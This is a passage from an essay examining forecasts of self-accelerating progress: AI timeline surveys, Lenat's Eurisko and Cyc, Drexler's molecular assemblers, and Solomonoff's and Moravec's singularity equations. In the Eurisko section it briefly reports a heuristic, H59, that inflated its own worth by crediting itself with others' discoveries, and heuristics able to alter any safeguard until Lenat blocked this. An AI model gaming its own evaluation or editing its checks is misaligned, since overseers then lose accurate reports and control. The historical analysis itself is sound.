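The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years in the future, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and that current predictions resembled past failures. They found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own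 lives, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The finding that experts disagree with each other is stronger than the finding that their forecasts resemble those of non-experts. If two experts' dates are fifty years apart, at least one must be badly wrong. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, later reported a spreadsheet error behind the comparison with non-experts. Even a perfect match would not show that the two groups are equally accurate, because they could favour dates the same number of years away for different reasons, a possibility noted in the paper.

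Armstrong and Sotala also explain why good dates would be hard to produce. Experts develop good judgment when they get quick feedback on their predictions, and nobody had yet seen a human-level AI. The paper distinguishes "grind", which is progress through steady work and money, from "insight", which depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Steady trends such as Moore's law make grind fairly predictable, but a forecaster who predicts intelligent computers from faster ones must show that no new insight is needed. McCarthy made the same point in 1977, when he said that AI needed 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, and that the Einsteins had to come first.

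Muehlhauser questions the common view that AI researchers have always promised too much. After reading several histories and many original forecasts, he found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerated even the hype of that period. Herbert Simon, for instance, is famous for predicting in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs, including some kinds of problem-solving.

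The most useful evidence is a survey from 1972, because it did not depend on who chose to publish a prediction. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take longer. So nearly three-quarters expected a longer wait than the famous optimists did. In Muehlhauser's view, the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. He knew of only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, all made by extrapolating computer power to estimates of the brain's computing power.

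He also found that a collection of forecasts like the one Armstrong and Sotala used came from a narrow set of people. About 70% of its entries came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or from people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Forecasts by people who read and talk to one another are not independent evidence, and a search through the machine-learning community might have produced quite different dates.

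These collections have a more basic limit as evidence about acceleration. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish dated predictions from conditional ones, of the form "if A, then B will happen", and analyse only the dated ones. The 95 dates are forecasts of when Good's condition would be met. They justify wide uncertainty about any new date, but missed dates neither support nor weaken the claim that progress would speed up once the condition was met.

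A missed date is evidence against acceleration only if the forecaster relied on acceleration to predict it. Someone who expected human-level AI in 1990 because early AI systems would speed up the research before then would have been wrong about the feedback loop as well as the date. Good's explosion begins only after the ultraintelligent machine exists, and Vinge based his window on a steady hardware trend, so their dates do not test the feedback loop. A better test is whether, in programs that were supposed to improve themselves, each improvement made the next one easier.

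## Eurisko and Cyc, two programs expected to improve themselves

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built two programs that he expected to learn faster the more they knew. Eurisko, which he conceived in 1976, could rewrite its own rules of thumb. Cyc, which he began in 1984, was meant to acquire common knowledge until it could read by itself and eventually do research. Lenat expected the feedback to start in machines far less capable than Good's, so the results are already known.

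### The program that ran out of ideas

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about which experiments are worth trying. One heuristic was to look for extreme cases. AM applied this to divisors and arrived at numbers with only two, which are the primes.

After its first 200 discoveries, AM began to produce useless ideas, such as numbers that are both odd and even. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets worked badly for numbers. He added new ones by hand, but the share rose only slightly.

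His next idea, which became Eurisko, was to store heuristics in the same form as mathematical concepts. The program could then experiment on them too, and its methods might keep up with its discoveries.

### How one heuristic rewrote another

Eurisko stored each concept as a "unit", a record with named slots. The unit for a weapon in a war game, for example, had slots for its type, the damage it did and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1000. A heuristic was also a unit, with slots for the conditions under which it applied, the actions it took and its past performance, so any heuristic could work on any other.

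Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, describes one rewriting step in detail:

1. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record, so the program added "generalise H12" to its list of tasks.
2. H12 had a quick preliminary test, made up of conditions joined by AND. A further heuristic changed AND to OR, so the new version passed the test if any one condition held.
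3. The new version passed the preliminary test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before. The program deleted it.
4. The program then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited changing AND to OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most were probably too sweeping, so the program obeyed each of them only some of the time and recorded the results. It permanently kept the rule about AND and OR and a variant of one other.

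This is literal self-improvement, because the program changed how it would search in future. But the improvement was small, because it prevented only one kind of wasted effort.

Larger changes were less successful. Lenat had stored the program's main control loop as units so that Eurisko could modify it, but every modification caused bugs. Eurisko also edited parts of its own code, for instance by replacing a slow test of equality with a faster and stricter one. Most of these edits were useless or harmful, though a few helped.

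One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of 1000. Lenat eventually found that it only added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Heuristics could change any of the program's code, including any safeguard, so he finally blocked them from changing a small part of the code.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. A ship had about 50 adjustable features and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, so nobody could test every design.

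Lenat had never played the game. He entered 146 concepts by hand, along with a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and turned the differences between winner and loser into design rules, which guided the next alterations. According to Johnson, it ran about 10,000 battles this way.

The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, the opponent destroyed 50 of Eurisko's ships and lost 19 of its own 20. The fleet won the American championship in 1981, and a very different fleet won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. The organisers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he won again, and he stopped competing.

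Lenat did much of the work himself. Each morning he read the results of the night's run, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He estimated the credit for the win at "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and wrote that neither could have won alone, though he credited the program with all the innovative designs. Since he reported no comparable run without his morning reviews, the victories do not show how far Eurisko would have improved unaided.

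The 1982 win is the best evidence that Eurisko's earlier learning helped its later work. The organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament, and Lenat told Johnson that a week would have been too short in the first year. Some general rules Eurisko had learned in 1981 still applied, such as a preference for nearly extreme designs, so it found a winning fleet faster.

But these were rules about a game, and many exploited its loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Such discoveries help a program design Traveller fleets, but they do not help it find new heuristics in other subjects, which the feedback loop required.

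### Why the gains ran out

Eurisko's results in mathematics were more modest. In about 500 hours, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics and seven useful new kinds of slot. None of the heuristics was a powerful new method for set theory or number theory.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown concluded that AM's success had depended on the form in which it stored ideas. AM defined each mathematical concept by a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by editing the program. According to Lenat, Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small edit often produced another meaningful concept. For instance, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a sensible, broader concept.

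As AM's discoveries became more complex, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small edits rarely produced anything useful. Small edits to heuristics worked even less well. Some heuristics had conditions or actions more than a page long, and changing a line of such code almost always broke it.

Lenat addressed this by dividing the code among dozens of specialised slots. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to three, and edits began to produce valuable heuristics again. However, people had designed much of this new notation. Eurisko added about one slot of its own for every seven heuristics it found, but preventing it from stalling in a new subject remained a research problem.

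This diagnosis explains why an early burst of discoveries is poor evidence of lasting acceleration. A program that makes small edits finds the ideas that are short and close together in its notation. Once it has found them, it needs a better notation, and inventing one is much harder than making another edit. In terms of the growth equation, the difficulty of finding ideas grew faster than the program's ability to find them.

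Eurisko only partly met the first two of the five enabling conditions. It could do the research task of writing valid heuristics, but it relied on Lenat to sort the good from the bad. Its output improved its searches within a subject, but seldom its general ability to learn. It probably did not meet the third condition, sufficiently high returns, though the evidence is indirect because Lenat's account gives no success rate over time. It did not meet the fourth, because human judgment and suitable notation were bottlenecks that more computing time did not remove. It met the fifth, since support from Xerox and two American defence agencies was adequate investment for a project of its size.

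### A new explanation and a larger forecast

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, gave a different explanation for the stall, which was that AM and Eurisko had known too little. They compared the programs to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from other trees to spread. They argued that a program that knew more would learn faster, and that the knowledge it gained would speed up its learning again. They noted that Minsky had made a similar claim in his afterword to a book by Vinge.

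Lenat had by now blamed the stall first on missing heuristics, then on unsuitable notation, and then on lack of knowledge. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that the super-mathematicians that seemed likely to follow AM had never appeared. But he noted that Lenat's attempts to explain and fix the problems were unusual in a field that tended to abandon its projects after a few impressive examples.

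Cyc, which Lenat ran at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, was the attempt to supply the missing knowledge. His team wanted to record what people know about the world but rarely write down. Lenat and Feigenbaum warned that without such knowledge, a program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that an old car with reddish spots had measles. The team went through encyclopaedia articles sentence by sentence and encoded what each writer had assumed the reader already knew. For instance, if an article said that a factory used coke to turn ore into metal, they recorded that coke and ore must each be worth less than the metal.

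The plan had three stages:

1. People would enter knowledge by hand at a roughly constant rate. This would take about a decade.
2. Once Cyc knew enough to understand ordinary text, reading would become faster than hand-coding. After about another decade, Cyc would have knowledge of human breadth and depth.
3. Beyond the limits of human knowledge there would be nothing left to read, so Cyc would learn by discovery and run its own research projects.

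Cyc started in 1984, so the first crossover would come in about 1994 and the second in about 2004. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the first stage to need fewer than a million frames (records like Eurisko's units), two hundred person-years and $50 million. Three rough estimates supported the figure of a million. One was based on 30,000 encyclopaedia articles at 30 frames each. Another, from Minsky, was about 800,000, based on a person storing four lasting memories an hour over the 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood.

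They had much less evidence for the take-off. They sketched a graph of how fast a program would learn as its knowledge grew, but did not base it on measurements. The graph showed discovery speeding up until the program reached the frontier of human knowledge. They wrote that no one would know whether the curve then rose or fell until a program had passed that point. This leaves open whether r would be above 1.

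The paper also makes a good argument against rapid discovery, although its target was highly parallel computers. It points out that a million people could not find a cure for cancer in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months or years and its results determine what to try next. The same limit would apply to Cyc's own research in the third stage.

In the late 1980s, when Cyc had about half a million entries, Lenat made the forecast more precise. He expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and ten times as many again by the end of 1994, which implies about 50 million. At roughly that point, he predicted, it would become cheaper for Cyc to learn mostly by itself and from online texts.

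### Forty years of entering knowledge

The crossover did not happen in 1994. Lenat (1995) reported that the team had spent about a hundred person-years and entered about a million axioms by hand, covering about 100,000 concepts. The number of axioms was a fiftieth of the number of entries he had forecast, although the comparison is rough because axioms and entries are different units.

In 2005 researchers at Cycorp, the company that had taken over the project, announced that Cyc finally contained enough knowledge to begin helping to add more. They used web searches to propose facts, and described the results as preliminary. People still wrote most of the general rules.

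Accounts written since Lenat's death in 2023 give approximate totals for the whole project:

| | Forecast for the first stage | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | under 1 million frames | about 30 million assertions |
| Labour | 200 person-years | about 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | about $200 million |
| Time | about 10 years | about 40 years |
| Learning mainly by reading | from the mid-1990s | never |

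These figures allow a rough test of the feedback loop. The team entered about 10,000 axioms per person-year up to 1995 and averaged about 15,000 over the whole project. If Cyc's growing knowledge had sharply accelerated its learning, output per person should have risen many times over. The actual increase is small enough that better editing tools, imported databases or a change in what counted as an assertion could explain it.

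Cyc's record is also stronger evidence against its forecast than the missed dates of Good and Vinge are against theirs, because the machines they predicted were never built. Lenat and Feigenbaum specified how much knowledge would be enough for take-off. Cyc eventually had entries for about a million well-known people, places and events, in addition to its general concepts. By a generous count, the project reached the specified size, but the take-off did not follow. A defender could reply that many of these entries were isolated facts, or that the threshold is higher than anyone thought, though no one can test the second reply without a new figure for the threshold.

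Later AI systems also undermined the assumption that hand-coding had to come first. Lenat and Feigenbaum mocked the hope that intelligence might come from a learning program that started from scratch, or from a neural net that was "big enough". Large language models have since acquired broad common knowledge by training on text, without a hand-built knowledge base. Knowledge may still make further learning easier, as Lenat believed, but hand-coding was not the only way to acquire it or the fastest.

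### The case for Cyc

*Doug Lenat: a twenty year bet* reports that some critics thought from early on that Lenat was following classical AI into a dead end. Cyc's supporters reply that it was a useful product whether or not it ever taught itself. Lenat described working prototypes that used common knowledge to search for information, combine databases and check them for contradictions. Supporters also say that Cyc could trace probable business connections among large numbers of people in seconds, while human researchers would need weeks, and that some institutions paid a lot for this.

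In July 2023, weeks before his death, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc could make language models more trustworthy. A language model can state falsehoods fluently, whereas Cyc derives its answers from explicit rules and can show each step. Their case for combining the two is reasonable and doesn't depend on the crossover.

Cyc's usefulness does show that it met the fifth enabling condition. Investors and customers kept paying for about four decades, far longer than the forecast required. Cyc failed the first condition because it could not read well enough to replace the people who entered its knowledge. There is little sign that it met the second, since what it knew hardly increased how fast it learned. The third remains untested for the discovery stage, which Cyc never reached. The bottleneck was still the need for skilled people to write rules by hand, which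 Lenat had hoped to escape after a decade, and additional money could only be used to hire more of them.

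## Drexler's forecast of self-replicating assemblers and automated engineering

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler cited Eurisko's Traveller victories as a sign that programs would learn to do engineering. He forecast molecular assemblers, machines smaller than a living cell that would build objects atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He also forecast automated engineering systems that would design new devices far faster than people can. Eurisko could change only its own software, but these systems would also design better computers to run on, which assemblers would build.

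### The route from proteins

Drexler started from biology. Every cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids into proteins, and Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* notes that the proteins themselves are usually machines or parts of machines. In a talk, *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, Drexler (1985) described how engineers could get from there to assemblers:

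1. Engineers learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes, and bacteria make them.
2. The proteins fit together into simple machines that hold reactive molecules in the right position to bond. In ordinary chemistry, the molecules collide at random in a liquid.
3. These machines build tougher ones, some as hard as diamond, that do not have to work in water.
4. The tougher machines can assemble almost any chemically stable arrangement of atoms, including themselves.

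A listener objected that predicting how a natural protein folds might take a billion years of computer time. Drexler replied that evolution selects proteins that fold correctly, whether or not anyone can predict the result. He said engineers could choose proteins that strongly favour one shape, which would make the problem far easier.

Drexler expected automated engineering systems to work about a million times faster than human engineers, finishing a year's work in about 32 seconds. He based this on a comparison of neurons with electronic parts. But the comparison covers only component speed, and the program Eurisko also ran on components much faster than neurons. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that a program could do engineering without thinking or talking like a person, so his forecast required a less capable machine than Good's did.

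### A ton of replicators in a day

Drexler's best-known calculation, reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), estimates how fast assemblers could multiply. He estimated that the parts a replicator would need (robot arms, a tape of instructions, a tape reader and a simple computer) would total fewer than 150 million atoms, but he assumed a billion to be safe. An arm that placed a million atoms a second, about as fast as the quickest enzymes work, would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

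One replicator working alone would build 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also builds copies, the number doubles 36 times in the same time and passes 68 billion. Assuming the machines are mostly carbon, together they would weigh little more than a milligram. Another eight hours of doubling would bring their weight to a ton.

The forecast depends much more on the accuracy of copying than on its speed. If each copy took ten times as long, a ton would take about a week. But if one atom in a million ends up in the wrong place, each copy has about a thousand faults. If a single fault can disable a machine, almost none of the copies work and the population never grows. To average one fault per copy, the arm must misplace only one atom in a billion. Cells copy DNA about that accurately, with the help of enzymes that find and correct mistakes, so the standard is not unreasonable. But Drexler's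 generous allowance for size does not show that an assembler could meet it.

### Production and design as separate loops

Copying increases production capacity, but copying alone gives only exponential growth. Bacteria already multiply this way, at about the speed Drexler assumed, until their food runs out. Brewers and drug companies use them on a large scale, but the growth rate does not rise because bacteria do not improve their own design.

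Design speed depends on a different feedback loop, like Solomonoff's, in which programs improve the computers they run on. This loop doesn't require self-replicating machines, but factories still have to build each new computer, and manufacturing delays would slow it.

Drexler expected each loop to remove the other's main constraint. Assemblers would build the computers that ran the design programs, and he calculated that molecular parts could shrink the working volume of a 1980s chip about a trillionfold. The design programs would then produce better assemblers, which might copy themselves faster. With a fixed design that doubles every 1,000 seconds, ten doublings take 10,000 seconds. If redesign made each doubling 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many doublings would mathematically fit into the same 10,000 seconds. Real growth could not reach this finite-time singularity, because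 some limit would intervene first, such as the supply of raw materials, waste heat or the time needed to test a new design.

Drexler also thought engineers would prepare designs for assemblers before any existed, so the change would be abrupt when the first one worked.

### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team at the University of Santa Clara had already designed a much larger version of the production loop, a self-replicating factory for the Moon. The final report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, which Freitas edited with William Gilbreath, described a "seed" of about 100 tons. Its robots would mine lunar soil, extract materials, cast parts and assemble them under a canopy of solar cells. The factory would copy itself in about a year, so ten years of doubling would turn 100 tons into roughly 100,000.

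The study also addressed whether a machine can make all of its own parts, a problem that is easy to overlook when picturing a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. The team thought it might be more practical to send microchips from Earth. If each copy needed 5% of its mass from Earth, the factory would have to import about 5,000 tons over the ten years. The imports would double every year along with everything else, so growth would depend on rockets.

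NASA never built the factory, so its claim about how the factory would grow is untested. That claim was narrower than Drexler's, because the factory could multiply without anyone finding a faster way to design things.

### The dates

Drexler disliked giving dates, but people always asked for them, according to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*. When Senator Al Gore asked at a hearing in June 1992, Drexler replied that 15 years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications. In 1994 he advised planners to allow 20 years if they were hoping for the benefits but only ten if they were worried about a competitor, according to Foresight Institute's *Changing the world with a nanofabricator that could make anything*. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a second-hand source, *Engines of Creation* set a deadline of 30 years.

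Other researchers gave similar dates. In 1995, *Wired* magazine asked Drexler and four others when the first molecular assembler would exist. Their answers ranged from 2000 to 2025 and averaged 2011.

| Made in | Forecast | Due | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Drexler: computer-aided design and robots start to shorten development times sharply | 1995–2015 | expired |
| 1986 | Drexler, as reported second-hand: assemblers | 2016 | expired |
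| 1992 | Drexler: large-scale applications | 2007 | expired |
| 1994 | Drexler: planning dates | 2004 and 2014 | expired |
| 1995 | *Wired* panel: first assembler | 2000–2025 | expired |
| 2005 | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist: advanced nanotechnology appears | 2025 | expired |
| 2005 | Kurzweil: widespread manufacturing with nanotechnology | late 2020s | open |

Some of these claims are weak, since an event that "would not be surprising" within 15 years may still be unlikely. But no assembler existed by any of the forecast dates that have passed. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit founded on Drexler's ideas, wondered in about 2018 whether the technology "always appears to be about 20 years in the future". Armstrong and Sotala found a similar pattern in forecasts of human-level AI.

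### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a spherical form of carbon, at first admired Drexler's work. According to Reason, in the early 1990s he gave copies of Drexler's books to Rice's governors and hoped to use two carbon nanotubes like chopsticks to pick up atoms. By 2001 he was arguing in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. The Foresight Institute, which sided with Drexler, links Smalley's opposition to fears that public alarm about nanotechnology would threaten government funding. His motives would not affect whether his chemistry was correct.

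Smalley made two objections to assemblers in 2001. An assembler's fingers are themselves made of atoms, so there is no room for all the fingers needed to control a reaction ("fat fingers"), and an atom may stick to the finger that carries it ("sticky fingers"). In an exchange with Smalley printed in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed a finger for every atom, and that enzymes and ribosomes bring molecules together in the right position to react without fingers.

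Smalley then asked whether the assembler would use something like enzymes. If it did, he argued, it would probably have to work in water and could not make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. If it did not, he asked what chemistry it would use, because pushing two molecules together does not ensure the desired reaction when the atoms around them also affect the result. Drexler answered that small mechanical devices would carry reactive molecules and press them together in a controlled way, without enzymes or a liquid.

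Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible was too strong, and Drexler had the better case on that point. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image and move single atoms, to bond carbon monoxide to an iron atom. This showed that positioning can produce at least some reactions. But an assembler would need a set of reactions that could build every part of itself quickly and almost without error. Nobody had demonstrated such a set, so Smalley's question about the chemistry remained a good one.

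### The 2006 review

The United States Congress asked for an independent assessment, which the National Research Council published as *A Matter of Size* (2006). *A Matter of Size* accepted that people could calculate the performance of molecular manufacturing in theory. But it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions would be possible, how fast and efficient the systems would be, or how many errors they would make, or identify the best research path. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

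The reviewers did not endorse Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible, but they left little basis for Drexler's dates. Drexler calculated the 1,000-second copying time from an assumed speed, and speed was among the quantities the reviewers called unpredictable.

### Molecular machines and AI-designed proteins

Chemists have since built many molecular machines, and three pioneers of the field won the Nobel Prize in 2016. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a track and joins amino acids in order. The molecule is a simple artificial version of a ribosome, but it cannot copy itself, and it takes hours to add each amino acid, while a bacterial ribosome adds several a second.

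Progress towards Drexler's rigid machines has been much slower. In 2005, the physicist Richard Jones listed six practical obstacles, including friction, the constant jostling of molecules by heat, and the difficulty of bringing in raw materials without letting in contaminants. In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, he writes that he does not think researchers have made much progress on them since. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) reports a preprint on placing carbon atoms precisely, but calls Drexler's vision "far from reality". Speed is also a problem. In 1989, researchers at IBM took about 22 hours to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. At that rate, placing the billion atoms of Drexler's replicator would take about 70,000 years.

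Protein design, the starting point of his route, has gone far better. Drexler reported in 1985 that researchers expected to design proteins from scratch within 10 or 15 years. Chemists made simple ones by the late 1980s, and in 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed one with a fold unknown in nature. Drexler was right that designers would not have to wait for a general solution to protein folding. AI has since made the work much faster. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and programs such as RFdiffusion, from Baker's group, generate new designs for a stated purpose. Baker and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

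Protein design programs have partly automated engineering, but they have not produced the feedback loops Drexler described. People still choose the goals, and laboratories still have to make and test the proteins, which can take weeks. The products are mostly drugs, vaccines and enzymes. They are not used to make the chips that run the design programs, so a better protein does little to speed up the design of the next one.

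In a July 2026 update to his notebook *Nanotechnology* (1995), the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that molecular technology keeps improving, but that even researchers inspired by Drexler ended up with projects closer to chemistry than to clockwork. He doubts this happened because they were too conservative to understand the original idea.

### Drexler's explanation

Drexler blames institutions more than physics for the slow progress toward assemblers. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), he argues that the promise of building with atomic precision helped win government money for nanotechnology, but that the field's leaders then redefined the word to cover almost any work on very small structures. In his account, stories about swarms of tiny robots made his proposals look like science fiction, and scientists rejected both. Useful work continued in chemistry and protein engineering under other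 names, but few people tried to combine the results into larger systems because those fields reward discoveries more than engineering.

Drexler had also changed the design. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living, self-copying assemblers, and that a desktop factory with machines fixed in place would be safer and more efficient. The factory could still make parts for another factory, so production could still grow exponentially.

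Drexler's account explains why most of the money went elsewhere, but not why those who did attempt an assembler made so little progress. One of them was Zyvex, a startup that, according to MIT Technology Review, intended to build Drexler's machine. Zyvex later sold nanotube materials and instruments. Drexler's original argument for why investment would continue, as Reason summarises it, was that there were many routes to assemblers and each offered rewards along the way, so researchers would advance even if they did not share his goal. Its weakness is that a company can make money from a new protein without turning it into part of an assembler.

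### What the record tests

Of the five enabling conditions, the most clearly unmet was a machine able to do the work. No assembler existed, and no program could design one unaided, so the link from each product to the next machine was also missing. Investment went to other kinds of nanotechnology. In 1985 Drexler had predicted a military race as urgent as the Manhattan Project, but it never began. We don't know whether returns to design effort would have been high enough, or what effect bottlenecks such as testing would have had.

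Drexler's dates were wrong, but his central claim, that assemblers and automated engineers would accelerate each other, remains untested. Forty years of slow progress make it less likely that anyone will build such machines soon, though they provide little evidence about what would happen if someone did.

Drexler's 1985 forecast about ordinary automation fared worse, because much of the technology it required arrived without the effect he predicted. He told space audiences that computer-aided design and robotics would cut decades of development to "a fraction of the time", probably starting between 1995 and 2015. By 2015, engineers routinely designed spacecraft on computers, and industrial robots were common. Yet NASA's Space Launch System, a rocket begun in 2011 that reused space shuttle engines, did not fly until 2022. One troubled project does not settle the question, and people still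 did most of the engineering. But better design tools did not shorten space development in general as he expected, which is evidence that design was not the only thing holding it back.

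## Computers that help design computers

A better chip helps engineers design the next one because it runs their design software, whereas a better rocket does little to help engineers design the next rocket. This feedback loop in computing has operated for more than fifty years. Between 1985 and 2001, Ray Solomonoff, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil all based models of accelerating progress on it, and in three of these models computing power reaches infinity.

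### What software took over

In 1971 Intel released the 4004, a processor with 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Engineers drew its layout by hand, and technicians cut the pattern into sheets of red plastic film, then shrank it photographically. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, announced in 2024, have 208 billion transistors, which would take a person about 6,600 years to place at one per second.

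Software took over circuit design in stages. In the 1970s, engineers began to use simulation programs such as SPICE, from the University of California, Berkeley, to predict how a circuit would behave before anyone built it. Other programs placed the components and routed the wires between them. From the late 1980s, engineers could describe in code what a circuit should do and have a synthesis program turn the description into a network of components. Computers also came to do most of the verification, the search for errors before manufacture. Verification grew more important after 1994, when a division error in the Pentium processor cost Intel $475 million.

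People still decide what a chip is for, choose its overall structure, write much of the code that describes it and judge whether the tests are good enough. Other engineers develop the manufacturing process. Factories that cost more than $10 billion then produce the chips, and an advanced chip takes about three months to make.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, considered how much faster this work goes with better computers. He imagined Intel's engineers having to use computers from 1998, or receiving sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that the time chips took to double in power, then about 18 months, would change by only a month or so either way, but acknowledged that he did not work at Intel. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a machine from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together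 and spend more on them, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new manufacturing methods might be a problem.

Both could be right, because a tool can be indispensable without determining how fast the work gets done. Suppose engineers spend a tenth of a 24-month design cycle waiting for computers. Computers twice as fast would save them about five weeks, and infinitely fast ones would save about ten. But the next chip has twice as many transistors to place and check, which may cancel out the five-week saving.

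### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered what would happen if computers did the research themselves. His model is more detailed than the series of ever-shorter doublings that Ord retells. It has two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = k × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and it starts at 1. x is the computing power a dollar buys, R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and k is a constant. The first equation describes buying more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set k so that the human community alone would double x every four years, and a community twice as large would double it every two.

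At any positive rate of spending, c reaches infinity in a finite time. If each year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices, c gets there in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5 years, only about 17 years longer than with the full budget.

To estimate a calendar date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He estimated that matching the computer science community would take 10,000 such machines, which would have cost $100 billion. If prices halved every four years, the machines would cost about $100 million by 2025. Spending another $10 million a year would then lead to the "infinity point" 11 years later, in about 2036.

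He did not expect a real infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He predicted instead that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He said this depended on computing continuing to get cheaper, which he called a matter of faith in past performance once the known technologies ran out. It also depended on someone finding a general theory of problem solving, which he considered the most critical bottleneck and thought might take one to 50 years.

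### Two shorter arguments

Yudkowsky made a simpler argument in 1996, which Robin Hanson quoted on a mailing list. It uses the same series that Ord retells, in which researchers run on the computers they improve and computer power reaches infinity after four years. The four years start when computer researchers "reach human equivalence", but the argument includes no date for that.

Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not the same as intelligence. Leitl (1996), another member of the list, disputed the premise, arguing that memory speeds were hardly rising and chip-making would soon reach physical limits. He was much too early about the limits, though moving data in and out of memory is still a bottleneck for AI chips. Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) called the scenario an illustration of positive feedback and not a plausible forecast, since there was no reason to assume the doublings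 would continue forever. But in the same message he said he thought he could build an intelligence with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, given computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. Nobody funded the project, so the claim remains untested.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, examined which assumptions lead to infinite computer speed. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. Speed then grows exponentially if a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, but reaches infinity in a finite time if computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed.

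His most realistic version, in which people and computers both contribute, is hard to test early. If the ordinary doubling time is two years, the infinity comes just two years after computers first contribute as much as people. Twenty years before that point, computers contribute only about a two-thousandth as much as people, and growth looks like a normal exponential, so a long record of steady growth is compatible with the equation.

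Moravec called his main assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He also tried weaker assumptions. If speed rises in proportion to knowledge (V = W), knowledge grows exponentially, but if speed rises with the square of knowledge (V = W²), knowledge again becomes infinite in a finite time. These are the cases r = 1 and r = 2 of the growth equation. A revised version, Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solves the general case and shows that any exponent above 1 in the growth equation produces a singularity, though none of the equations specifies a calendar date.

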